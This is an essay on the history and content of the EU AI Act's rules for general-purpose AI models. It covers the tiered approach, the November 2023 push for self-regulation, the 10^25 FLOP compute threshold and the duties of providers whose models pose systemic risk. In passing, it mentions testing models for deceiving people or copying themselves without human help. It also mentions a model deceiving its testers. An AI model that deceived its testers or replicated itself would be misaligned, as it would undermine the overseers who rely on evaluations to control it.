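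Of the groups closest to the frontier-risk experts, The Future Society is the one whose timing most suggests that it influenced the Commission. It published a detailed blueprint for a tiered approach, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), on 27 September, five days before the Commission made its suggestion. The blueprint set out which requirements should apply to each tier and how to enforce them. Five days is very little time for a new paper to change the Commission's position, but The Future Society had worked on the subject for two years and may well have shared its ideas with officials earlier.

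Bas, writing for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an organisation that works on catastrophic risks from AI, made the most specific proposal. He wanted a separate class of "frontier models", with an initial threshold of 10^24 FLOPs, which seven existing models exceeded. Independent experts would test models in this class for dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people or copying themselves without human help. His paper is dated October, so it is unlikely to have prompted the suggestion that the Commission made in the first days of that month.

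Researchers had discussed compute thresholds before then. In July 2023, a paper on frontier AI regulation by Markus Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 FLOPs as an example of a simple threshold for potentially dangerous models. Bas cited the paper in his definition of a frontier model, and took the idea of "know your customer" checks from Brakel and Uuk. These citations show how proposals spread among frontier-risk experts, but none connects the proposals to the Commission.

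*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits the "Center for AI Governance" with introducing the idea of regulating models by compute. The evidence for this is thin, because the source the paper cites is a study of how training compute has grown.

No document connects any of these proposals to what the Commission said on 2–3 October. The tiered structure could easily have come from the Digital Services Act, which the Commission enforces against the largest platforms. Frontier-risk experts are more likely to have been the source of the compute criterion, since researchers in their field had been promoting it and EU platform law had no counterpart. The criterion cannot have come from the US executive order that set a compute threshold, because it appeared in the Spanish paper almost two weeks earlier. But Mozilla and Bruegel had also raised compute, and Parliament already wanted providers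 to report it.

### Objections to the criteria

Google responded to the Spanish plan in October with a non-paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. The company still wanted the Act to regulate general-purpose systems only in high-risk uses. It called compute, training data and user numbers "unsuitable" for deciding which models belonged in a higher tier, if there had to be one.

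Google argued that more compute makes a model more capable only if the model's design, training method and data stay the same. Better methods can achieve the same performance with less compute, and a small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one. Two models trained with equal compute can differ greatly in safety if only one developer has tested its model and filtered the data. User numbers are known only after release and are hard to count when many products use the same model. A system with few users can still do great damage if those users are malicious or make decisions in a critical sector.

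Google preferred to test what a model can do, and compared this to crash-testing a car instead of inspecting the factory. This principle is sensible, and frontier-risk experts largely shared it. Bas also wanted tests for dangerous capabilities. But Google acknowledged that suitable benchmarks were not yet established, and proposed leaving the tests, thresholds and safeguards to voluntary codes. In practice, its objection to using compute as the criterion would have left the top tier without a binding one for some time.

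The European AI Forum, an association of AI companies, made a similar complaint on 24 October, together with the German model developer Aleph Alpha and two smaller firms, Lengoo and Nyonic. The forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) objected to using compute alone to define the tiers, because a fixed figure would need constant updating and would be easy to evade. It did not oppose having tiers.

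The forum went further than Google and denied any correlation between compute and capabilities. That claim is hard to defend, since research cited by Bas found a strong correlation between training compute and performance. In its statement, the forum also treated FLOPs as a measure of a computer's speed, although a training threshold counts total operations.

As an alternative, the forum proposed stricter rules for closed models. A provider that published its model, documentation of its risks and a guide to responsible use would have only the obligations that applied to everyone. Other providers would need outside red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards. This would have favoured companies that publish their models over companies that keep them private, such as OpenAI. Bas thought the most capable open models needed particularly careful testing, because a developer cannot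 control a model once anybody can download it.

In December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, proposed another basis for the top tier: a model's demonstrated effect on society, measured for example by its number of users, paying customers or applications built on it. This approach would capture models that many people already rely on, but a dangerous new model would not qualify until it had become popular.

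A compute threshold avoids that delay, because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, and a regulator can check the figure without agreeing on what counts as dangerous. Bas still accepted much of the criticism. He noted that a given amount of compute becomes cheaper over time, and that some narrow systems, such as models for drug discovery, can be dangerous despite using little of it. He therefore wanted regulators to revise the threshold and combine it with other measures.

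These objections are strong if compute is meant to measure how dangerous a model is, but weaker if it only determines which models regulators examine first and regulators can also add models below the threshold. The co-rapporteurs' list of 8 November combined compute with benchmark results, the type of measure Google preferred. The final Act also allows the Commission to consider other criteria alongside its threshold of 10^25 FLOPs.

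### Why Parliament saw the tiers as a concession

In June, Parliament had demanded that every provider of a foundation model assess and reduce its risks with the help of independent experts. Under the October plan, providers below the top tiers mainly had to test and document their own models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) describes this as Parliament giving up its demand for uniform rules.

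Rights groups had more to lose from this change than frontier-risk experts. A model can discriminate against job applicants without being especially capable, and the AI Now brief had argued that companies using a model cannot fully correct such problems. Bas, by contrast, thought limiting the rules to a handful of providers could justify even stricter duties for those providers. Parliament's concession therefore suited people worried about the most capable models, whether or not they had suggested it.

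Still, some supporters of broad coverage accepted the compromise. In a later article, the Mozilla Foundation wrote that tiers would help ensure the strictest safeguards for the biggest and most capable models. Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* describes a joint letter that called the Spanish proposal balanced and presented it as a refinement of Parliament's position.

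Stanford CRFM's proposal shows that a tiered law could keep part of that position. All commercial providers would disclose their data sources, compute, known risks and test results, which the centre judged would add fairly little cost. Only high-impact models would face outside audits and rules on data governance, energy efficiency and cybersecurity.

Parliament also had practical reasons to compromise. The Council was divided over foundation models, and the last trilogue under the Spanish presidency was due in December. Taylor Wessing warned that missing it could delay the Act considerably or even cause it to fail, because Belgium would take over the presidency in January and a European election would follow in the summer. Despite the concession, the talks broke down on 10 November over whether there should be binding rules for foundation models at all.

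## The French, German and Italian attempt to remove binding rules, November 2023

On 9 November, France, Germany and Italy told the other governments that they opposed any rules for foundation models. The talks broke down the next day, when Parliament's negotiators walked out of the meeting. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that France opposed the rules first and then won German and Italian support, and that their opposition put the whole Act at risk.

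The three governments opposed Spain, which was negotiating for the entire Council. No single government could veto the Act, because the Council passes such laws by qualified majority. But the three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, and they needed only one more government to block the law.

On 15 November Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, mentioned a possible solution, which was to leave foundation models to a later implementing act, much as the Council had suggested in 2022. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* quotes him as adding that delegating the matter was "not the desired scenario".

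### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

France and Germany each had a company to protect. *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) calls the German government an enthusiastic champion of Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch. France had Mistral AI, which was a few months old. According to Social Europe, Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels over the summer and put Cédric O in charge of its EU relations. O, a co-founding adviser to the company, had been France's digital minister until 2022 and was still close to President Macron.

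O had already helped launch an open letter in which 150 companies argued that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. The Innovator's *The EU AI Act’s Endgame* quotes his later argument that rules for foundation models would probably prevent European ones from emerging. He thought the rules would also stop European companies from using models as good as those available to their foreign competitors. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, objected publicly that former ministers should not lobby on subjects they had been responsible for.

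In October, officials from the three countries met technology companies to discuss industrial cooperation on AI. Afterwards the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly" regulation that included general-purpose AI.

Observers disagree about whose lobbying mattered most. AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good*, a letter in favour of regulation, attributes the pressure to non-European interests. Wang (2025) argues in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, that EU legislators resisted the large American companies until June 2023 and gave way only after European firms became involved. According to Wang, these firms had better access to their governments, seemed more credible and shared the goal of technological sovereignty.

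Wang's explanation fits the three governments' stated reasons better, although it probably gives the European firms too much credit for the tiers. The Commission had suggested the tiers in early October, partly to spare start-ups. The American companies had also been asking for more than a year for the duties to fall on whoever uses a model. Mistral and Aleph Alpha won support for that request inside the Council, which Google and Microsoft would have found hard to do themselves.

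### The case for self-regulation

France, Germany and Italy set out their position in a non-paper on 18 November 2023, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They rejected a two-tier approach and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

The mandatory part was a model card, a document in which a developer describes its model's capabilities and limits. In line with industry practice, the card might list the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. A new AI governance body could write guidelines and check how developers applied them. Companies could report breaches to the body, which would make suspected breaches public.

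Developers would face no sanctions at first. If they repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the problem, the EU could introduce penalties after an observation period and a further impact assessment.

The governments argued mainly that the risks lie in how people apply AI, so the Act should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. They accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, the products built on foundation models. Meyer explains that under their plan the Act would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, compared a foundation model to a programming language. Willison (2023) quotes him as saying that governments ban malware but do not regulate the language C, even though somebody could write malware in it.

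Their objection to "un-tested norms" was more persuasive. In late 2023 regulators had no established tests for dangerous capabilities, and even supporters of a compute threshold expected it to need revision. A mistake in a regulation takes years to correct, whereas a code can change as developers learn which tests work. The three countries also belonged to the G7, which had just agreed principles for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima process, and a European code could build on those. If the EU instead imposed costly duties, American companies could afford them more easily than Europe's few developers could.

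On 23 November, 33 industry bodies wrote to the negotiators in support of regulating AI according to its uses. They objected that the concept of a "high-impact" model "cannot be measured and is not future-proof" (Agence Europe, *Thirty organisations insist on need to base approach to legislation*, 2023). In the letter, published by the trade association DigitalEurope (2023), they also cited Commission data indicating that a company with 50 employees could spend well over €300,000 on compliance to put a single AI product on the market.

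That figure is poor evidence against rules for foundation models, because it applies to a small company selling an AI product. Such a company might pay even more if the model's developer did not have to give it the information it needs.

The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 companies, recognised this problem. It supported the three governments and opposed a tier based on FLOPs, but warned that companies using a poorly documented model would face legal risks they could not manage. European model developers might then lose customers to larger rivals that could afford to cover those risks. The association therefore accepted a clearly defined list of minimum duties for model developers, which went further than the code the three governments wanted.

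### The experts' counter-campaign

Yoshua Bengio was among the first prominent scientists to object. Stanford CRFM quotes him as saying that an exemption for foundation models "goes completely against the European values of protecting the public". He made a fuller case in Le Monde on 27 November with thirteen other specialists, including Nicolas Miailhe, the president of The Future Society. Their article, *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle* (Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, 2023), called foundation models unreliable and poorly understood even by their designers, and predicted a wave of disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents.

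Much of the article was about French industry. The signatories argued that makers of aircraft, cars and medical technology had built their success on the safety of critical functions. Without rules for foundation models, these companies would be responsible for faults in a component they could not inspect, while its developer escaped responsibility. The signatories also thought that complying with EU rules would give Mistral and similar companies a mark of trust to advertise. As in the Future of Life Institute's May 2022 paper, frontier-risk experts used economic arguments that politicians with little interest in catastrophic risk could accept.

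Bengio also signed open letters with Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. In one letter, quoted by The Innovator, the signatories argued that severe risks "won’t be mitigated at all" unless developers deal with them in the model itself. Only developers know the training data, the design of the safeguards and the likely weaknesses. The signatories estimated that the rules would affect fewer than 20 companies worldwide, each worth more than $100 million, and would spare thousands of European businesses work they could not do properly.

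On 24 November Daniel Privitera, head of the Center for AI Risks and Impacts, argued in an interview with Table.Media that strict rules should apply only to the strongest models. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government, warning that a weakened or failed Act "would be regarded as a historic failure" (Bareis, 2023, *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*).

The Future of Life Institute responded directly to the non-paper. It thought the law could reasonably treat OpenAI's models as products because OpenAI charges for access to them. It argued that few other products can give people instructions for making malware or weapons. It also noted that X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation and that the Commission had been unable to stop it. Requiring model cards would change little, because Google researchers had introduced them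 in 2019 and many developers already used them. The cards also relied on developers' assessments of their own models.

Bareis questioned how self-regulation could be mandatory if nobody enforced it. The three governments had provided for a supervisory body and possible later penalties, so he overstated the point when he claimed that the plan had no external check or sanctions. But any penalty would have required repeated breaches, an observation period and another round of policy-making, so a developer would have faced little risk of one for several years.

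Rights groups took the same side. Agnès Callamard, Amnesty International's secretary general, urged the three governments to stop delaying the negotiations, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Atomium, a European science and democracy organisation, wrote to Macron, Chancellor Scholz and Prime Minister Meloni that companies left to regulate themselves might put profit before public safety. Germany's data protection authorities also opposed self-regulation, according to Table.Media.

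Small businesses were useful allies for the frontier-risk experts because the governments claimed to be protecting innovation. Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* reports that the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents more than 45,000 companies, again warned that compliance work would shift to its members. The alliance wanted outside assessment of the largest foundation models but did not want to hinder new European ones. In the alliance's *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, its president, Oliver Grün, supports rules only for models that dominate the market. The alliance shared the experts' immediate aim but would have selected models by market power, not by potential danger.

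The campaigners also cited public opinion. ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence, published a YouGov poll of 1,000 people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Davies (2023), in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, reports that more than two-thirds supported regulating foundation models. More than 80 percent wanted companies that create AI models to be legally liable for damage.

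AI scientists were divided, however, so politicians who wanted to follow expert advice had to decide which experts to believe. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, sided with Cédric O.

### Stanford's compromise

Stanford CRFM published its two-tier proposal on 1 December as a compromise between the negotiators, and stressed that the proposal was not its ideal law. It based the lower tier on transparency because Parliament, Spain and the three governments all accepted some form of it. For the upper tier, it took internal red-teaming from the US executive order of October 2023 and outside audits from the Spanish plan.

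The proposal also challenged companies to say which requirements were expensive. It argued that developers already needed most of the basic information to run their business. It predicted somewhat higher costs for describing training data and risks, and could not estimate the cost of the stricter duties.

Two of the five authors, Rishi Bommasani and Marietje Schaake, later helped to draft the Code of Practice, as did Privitera. In their acknowledgements, the five thanked Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute and Markus Anderljung, whose paper on frontier regulation had discussed compute thresholds. They therefore knew the frontier-risk experts' arguments, but still preferred to base the upper tier on demonstrated impact rather than training compute.

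### How the deadlock ended

The Commission had circulated its own compromise on 19 November, the day after the non-paper. It kept stricter rules for the most powerful models, which it now called general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", and introduced codes of practice. Meyer called it "weak sauce" compared with Parliament's position.

Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament, argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would need to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information sharing, all of which Parliament was already asking for. By 27 November, Parliament's negotiators would accept a code as long as the law also contained basic duties for developers and binding rules for models with systemic risk. Spain replied that it would not go beyond codes. This probably reflected the limits of its mandate more than its own preference, because the next day it asked the other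 governments to consider binding requirements.

On 28 November, Spain sent them a draft that gave each side something. The Council of the EU described its contents as "only very limited obligations", which would have appealed to the three governments. But providers of the most capable models would still have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. They could show compliance by following a code of practice.

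| | The three governments, 18 November | Spanish draft, 28 November | Political agreement, 8 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter tier? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main duties for every model | A model card | Evaluation, documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | Documentation, compliance with copyright law and a summary of training data |
| Extra duties for the most capable models | None | Risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | The same, plus evaluation, adversarial testing and energy reporting |
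| Purpose of the code | To take the place of binding duties | To show compliance with them | To help providers comply with them |

The final trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December. According to Agence Europe, the negotiators settled the rules for foundation models during the first 22 hours, and Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. The Council did better in the second part of the talks, when it won exceptions to the ban on real-time facial recognition by the police. Progress on policing would have made it easier for the governments to accept the rules for models, though no negotiator described the two outcomes as a trade.

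Both sides were also short of time. The German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act* notes that they could not have held another trilogue before the end of the year. The negotiators' own explanations were brief and rather flattering to themselves. Benifei credited "the resilience of the European Parliament", while Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, used *The European AI Act is here!* (2023) to praise the commitment of EU leaders.

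The three governments still had to approve the result. Table.Media's *Political agreement on the AI Act* (2023) notes that Germany had wanted a different outcome on the most difficult points and that its reaction was uncertain. The member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024.

The deal's terms suggest why the three governments did not block the Act. Most models would have only transparency duties, and open-source models would be largely exempt unless they posed a systemic risk. This helped Mistral, which had released its first model openly. Neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha had yet released a model near the compute threshold. The deal also kept the codes the governments had wanted. To stop the Act, they would have needed a fourth government willing to discard nearly three years of work over rules that mainly affected American companies.

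ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* lists the defeat of the exemption among the group's achievements. This claim is hard to accept because Parliament had walked out before the campaign began, and the Commission had proposed keeping binding rules before most of the open letters appeared. The experts' letter to Berlin has the same date as the Spanish draft, so it cannot explain that text.

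The campaign may have mattered more in the last ten days. The final agreement was stricter than the Spanish draft in some respects, with a lower compute threshold and a duty of adversarial testing. Public criticism from well-known scientists, small businesses and rights groups may also have made it harder for the three governments to recruit a fourth. But Parliament was the only one of these actors that could refuse to pass the law, and its refusal better explains why the tier survived.

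### How codes of practice entered the Act

Codes of practice for general-purpose models appeared in the Commission's compromise one day after France, Germany and Italy had asked for codes of conduct, and they remained in every later version. Neither the Council's 2022 position nor Parliament's June 2023 position had relied on them. Agence Europe describes them as the codes the three countries had called for, now in a supporting role.

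Other parts of the Spanish draft also resembled the non-paper. A footnote proposed mentioning model cards in the Act, and the codes were to take account of "international approaches", which would include the G7's principles. The three governments are therefore the most likely source of the codes. The Commission had very little time, just one day, to take the idea from the non-paper itself, but it had known for more than a week that the three governments opposed binding rules. It could also have drawn on other models, including the disinformation code that X had left and Google's October proposal for voluntary codes.

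The Act made signing a code optional but the underlying duties binding, the reverse of what the three governments had wanted. Under the Spanish draft, the Commission would also approve the code, monitor how companies carried it out and encourage revisions as standards developed.

The draft allowed the Commission to invite providers and national authorities to take part in writing the codes, while civil society and other interested parties could "support the process". It did not put independent researchers in charge. The three governments had likewise expected model cards to follow developers' best practices. In 2024 the AI Office instead chose independent experts to draft the code, which explains how to comply with the law. They included Bengio, who had campaigned against replacing the law with a code.

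## The compute threshold and the systemic-risk tier in the law

Under the political agreement of December 2023, the most capable models would carry extra duties, but companies needed a way to tell whether their models qualified. The final Act bases the systemic-risk tier on a model's capabilities and uses training compute as a first indication of those capabilities.

Two definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page set out the tier's purpose. "High-impact capabilities" match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A "systemic risk" is specific to such capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to the products that other companies build on the models.

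*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* calls these definitions tautological because they compare models with one another and never name a level of danger. A strict reading of the word "specific" could also exclude most of the risks that OpenAI listed for GPT-4, since they had already appeared in smaller models, even if more capable models made them much worse. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it. The loose wording lets regulators respond to dangers that nobody foresaw in 2023, but it also left room for a later dispute over which risks the definition covers.

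### How a model enters the tier

A model belongs to the systemic-risk tier if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOPs. The Commission therefore does not have to test a model before the extra duties apply.

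The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. Early notice is possible because developers allocate the compute in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out.

In its notification, the provider can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the burden of proof is on the provider, and the model stays in the tier if the Commission finds the arguments too weak. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares this right to one in the Digital Markets Act, which lets large platforms contest their status. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms have to go to court to do so. The paper suggests lawmakers added the right because so little was known about the risks of these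 models, and it expects the vague definitions to encourage providers to use it.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, or one whose provider failed to notify it. *Annex XIII* lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside a model
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related measures such as cost, time and energy use
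- the types of input and output, including biological sequences
- test results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users.

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish and update a list of the models in the tier, while protecting trade secrets.

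Outside experts have a formal role through the scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk tier. The panel must include its reasons and the relevant facts. It has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, and an alert requires a simple majority of members under the rules in SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, so the full panel needs at least 31 votes to issue one. The Commission can then decide whether to investigate.

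An alert does not depend on compute, so the panel can flag a small model that turns out to be dangerous. But the model must still be general-purpose. A program that only designs proteins would normally fall outside these rules, however dangerous it was, although a general model that also handles biological sequences could qualify.

### Calculating a model's training compute

For an ordinary language model, a common rule of thumb estimates the compute of the main training run from two numbers:

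training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that the model learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute in FLOPs | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
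|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion in use per token | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

For the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the estimated training compute is 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion training tokens, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta's paper gives the same figure. This is nearly four times the final threshold of 10^25, but well below the 10^26 in the Spanish presidency's draft of 28 November 2023. The difference matters because Meta let anyone download the model, and the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to the systemic-risk tier. GPT-3 would have needed about 32 times as much compute to reach the final threshold.

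DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The formula counts only those 37 billion, so the result is low for a model of its size.

The legal total can be higher than these estimates because it includes all computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objects that a developer may discard much of its synthetic data and cannot work out how much compute went into the part it kept. This problem matters for models close to the threshold, but not for those that exceed it several times over.

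In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover. Its earlier working paper had suggested a figure such as 10^22 FLOPs as the threshold for counting a model as general-purpose, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The final guidelines raised this to 10^23 FLOPs and added a second criterion, whether the model can generate language, images or video. By these criteria GPT-3 is a general-purpose model, though far below the systemic-risk tier.

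The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only some modifications create a new model with a new provider. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOPs, which is more than the threshold for the systemic-risk tier itself.

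This protects small companies that adapt a model for their customers. It also means someone could remove the safeguards from a downloaded model with little compute and not become its provider under the Act. The original provider would have to anticipate such misuse when assessing the model's risks.

### What the tier requires

Under Article 53, nearly all providers of general-purpose models have the documentation, copyright and training-data duties that the negotiators agreed in December 2023. Article 54 requires those based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Providers in the systemic-risk tier have four further duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

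- to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

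These broad duties do not specify which dangerous capabilities a provider must test for, how much risk is acceptable or when a provider must hold back a model. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm, such as a death, major disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental-rights law. If a developer caught its model deceiving testers before any harm followed, the definition would probably not cover the deception.

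The Code of Practice was meant to supply the missing detail. Article 56 covered how the Commission should organise the drafting and set a deadline of 2 May 2025. Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written at the Commission's request, providers can rely on the code to show that they comply. A provider that meets a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply.

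### What changed after the November draft

The Council of the EU document of 28 November 2023 already had the basic structure of the final rules, including the right of rebuttal and the panel's alerts. The negotiators then changed much of the content within that structure.

| | Presidency draft, 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOPs | 10^25 FLOPs, counted cumulatively |
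| 10,000 business users in the EU | Enough to place a model in the tier | One criterion for designation |
| Harms in the definition of systemic risk | Harm to "products, capital and services" and society, including national security, public policy and public health | Harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society |
| Notification | Within two weeks of meeting a condition | Also within two weeks of it becoming known that the model will meet it |
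| Designation criteria | Parameters or data, training cost, and benchmarks | Seven criteria, including autonomy, access to tools and number of users |
| How the Commission changes the threshold | Implementing act | Delegated act |
| Model evaluation | Required for every general-purpose model | Required only in the systemic-risk tier, with adversarial testing |
| Risks a provider must assess | From release and use | From development, release and use |

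Under the draft, a model could enter the tier because enough businesses used it, whatever its capabilities. The final Act kept the same user threshold, but reaching it only gives the Commission a reason to consider designating the model. This change made capability matter more than popularity, which suited frontier-risk experts better than those who wanted to regulate models by their actual effect on society.

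The draft's definition of systemic risk did not mention fundamental rights. Negotiators had added them by 7 December, the date of the leaked compromise that *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* analyses. The addition most likely came from Parliament, since its June 2023 position required providers to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

According to the same analysis, the December text still required a systemic risk to have both a significant market effect through its reach and harmful effects on the public. The final Act requires only one of the two. This small change matters for a model that has few users but could help one of them cause a disaster.

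Adding "development" also brought the text closer to what frontier-risk experts wanted, because a model can be stolen or behave dangerously before its release. But the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The rules can apply to internal use if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A company that kept a powerful model purely for its own research could therefore still avoid the rules.

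The draft described high-impact models as potentially risky because people may not know or understand their outputs when the models are developed and released. The final definitions omit this idea, which these experts might have liked to keep. Recital 111 retains a milder version, that a model's full capabilities may become clearer once people use it.

The procedure for changing the threshold moved in Parliament's favour. The presidency preferred implementing acts because they involved governments more, but it told governments that it would probably have to concede some delegated acts. The Commission adopts delegated acts, and either Parliament or the Council can block them.

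### Why the threshold fell tenfold

The threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25 within nine days. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), citing Euractiv, describes a 7 December compromise that included the lower figure and the new list of designation criteria. During the trilogue, negotiators had discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, which takes the range from a study by The Future Society.

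There seems to be no public record of a negotiator explaining the final choice. The Commission came closest at a press conference on 11 December. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* reports that the Commission had chosen the criterion to include important generative models. The Commission did not say which existing models qualified, leaving companies to work that out.

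This explanation fits the models then on the market. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 FLOPs, so the draft's compute threshold would initially have covered none. The trigger based on business users would still have brought popular models into the tier. Once the negotiators removed that trigger, they needed a lower compute threshold for the tier to include any model without an individual decision by the Commission. The two changes may well have been connected, although the known texts do not show which came first.

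Spain could have taken the figure of 10^26 from the US executive order of 30 October 2023, which required developers to report on models above that level. Spain had already proposed using compute before the order, however, and the July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues is another possible source of the figure. The draft left out the order's lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

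This evidence does not show that the final threshold came from frontier-risk experts. Anderljung and colleagues gave an example threshold ten times higher, and Bas had proposed one ten times lower.

### Too high or too low?

Two days after the deal, Hacker (2023) argued in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* that the 10^25 threshold was too high. To his knowledge, only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. He urged the Commission to use a delegated act to lower it to 10^24, which would also cover GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. He thought these models already showed systemic risks.

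Hacker also worried that the Act required too little below the threshold. He wanted every provider to carry out red-teaming because even smaller models might help people create malware or chemical and biological weapons. He recommended that developers keep models above about 10^23 FLOPs on their own servers rather than release them openly, since users can easily remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

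He did not think a lower threshold would cost much. He cited a study by The Future Society, which estimated compliance at roughly 1 percent of development costs for models around 10^24 FLOPs. The organisation supported such rules, but even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be a small part of a large developer's budget.

By contrast, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had anticipated. Many companies had already spent more than $10 million on a training run, and he guessed that Mistral was one of them.

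Their views are compatible, because Hacker was counting the models on the market in December 2023 and Clark was looking ahead. Clark's prediction has held up well. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

### Whether compute identifies the right models

The dispute over compute as a criterion continued after the law passed. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, accept that companies need clear criteria and that a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty. But they object to compute because it measures only one part of how a developer makes a model.

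They also quote the Commission's reason for using it, which is that the capabilities of models above the threshold "are not yet well enough understood". This modest claim justifies a closer look at the largest models without implying that they are all dangerous or that smaller ones are safe. The Act accordingly lets providers rebut the classification of a large model and lets the Commission designate smaller ones.

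Google warned in 2023 that better methods would need less compute, and newer designs support this. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. For models of equal size, the formula above would put Griffin's training compute at less than a sixth of the standard model's. If that reduction held at the largest scale, a model trained with 1.7 × 10^24 FLOPs could match a conventional one at the threshold. One design's result does not establish that it would, but DeepSeek-V3 shows that a model trained with well below 10^25 FLOPs can be highly capable.

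Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, creates a similar gap. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but Recital 111 does not clearly require a developer to add the compute used to train the larger model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers models distilled from those above its threshold.

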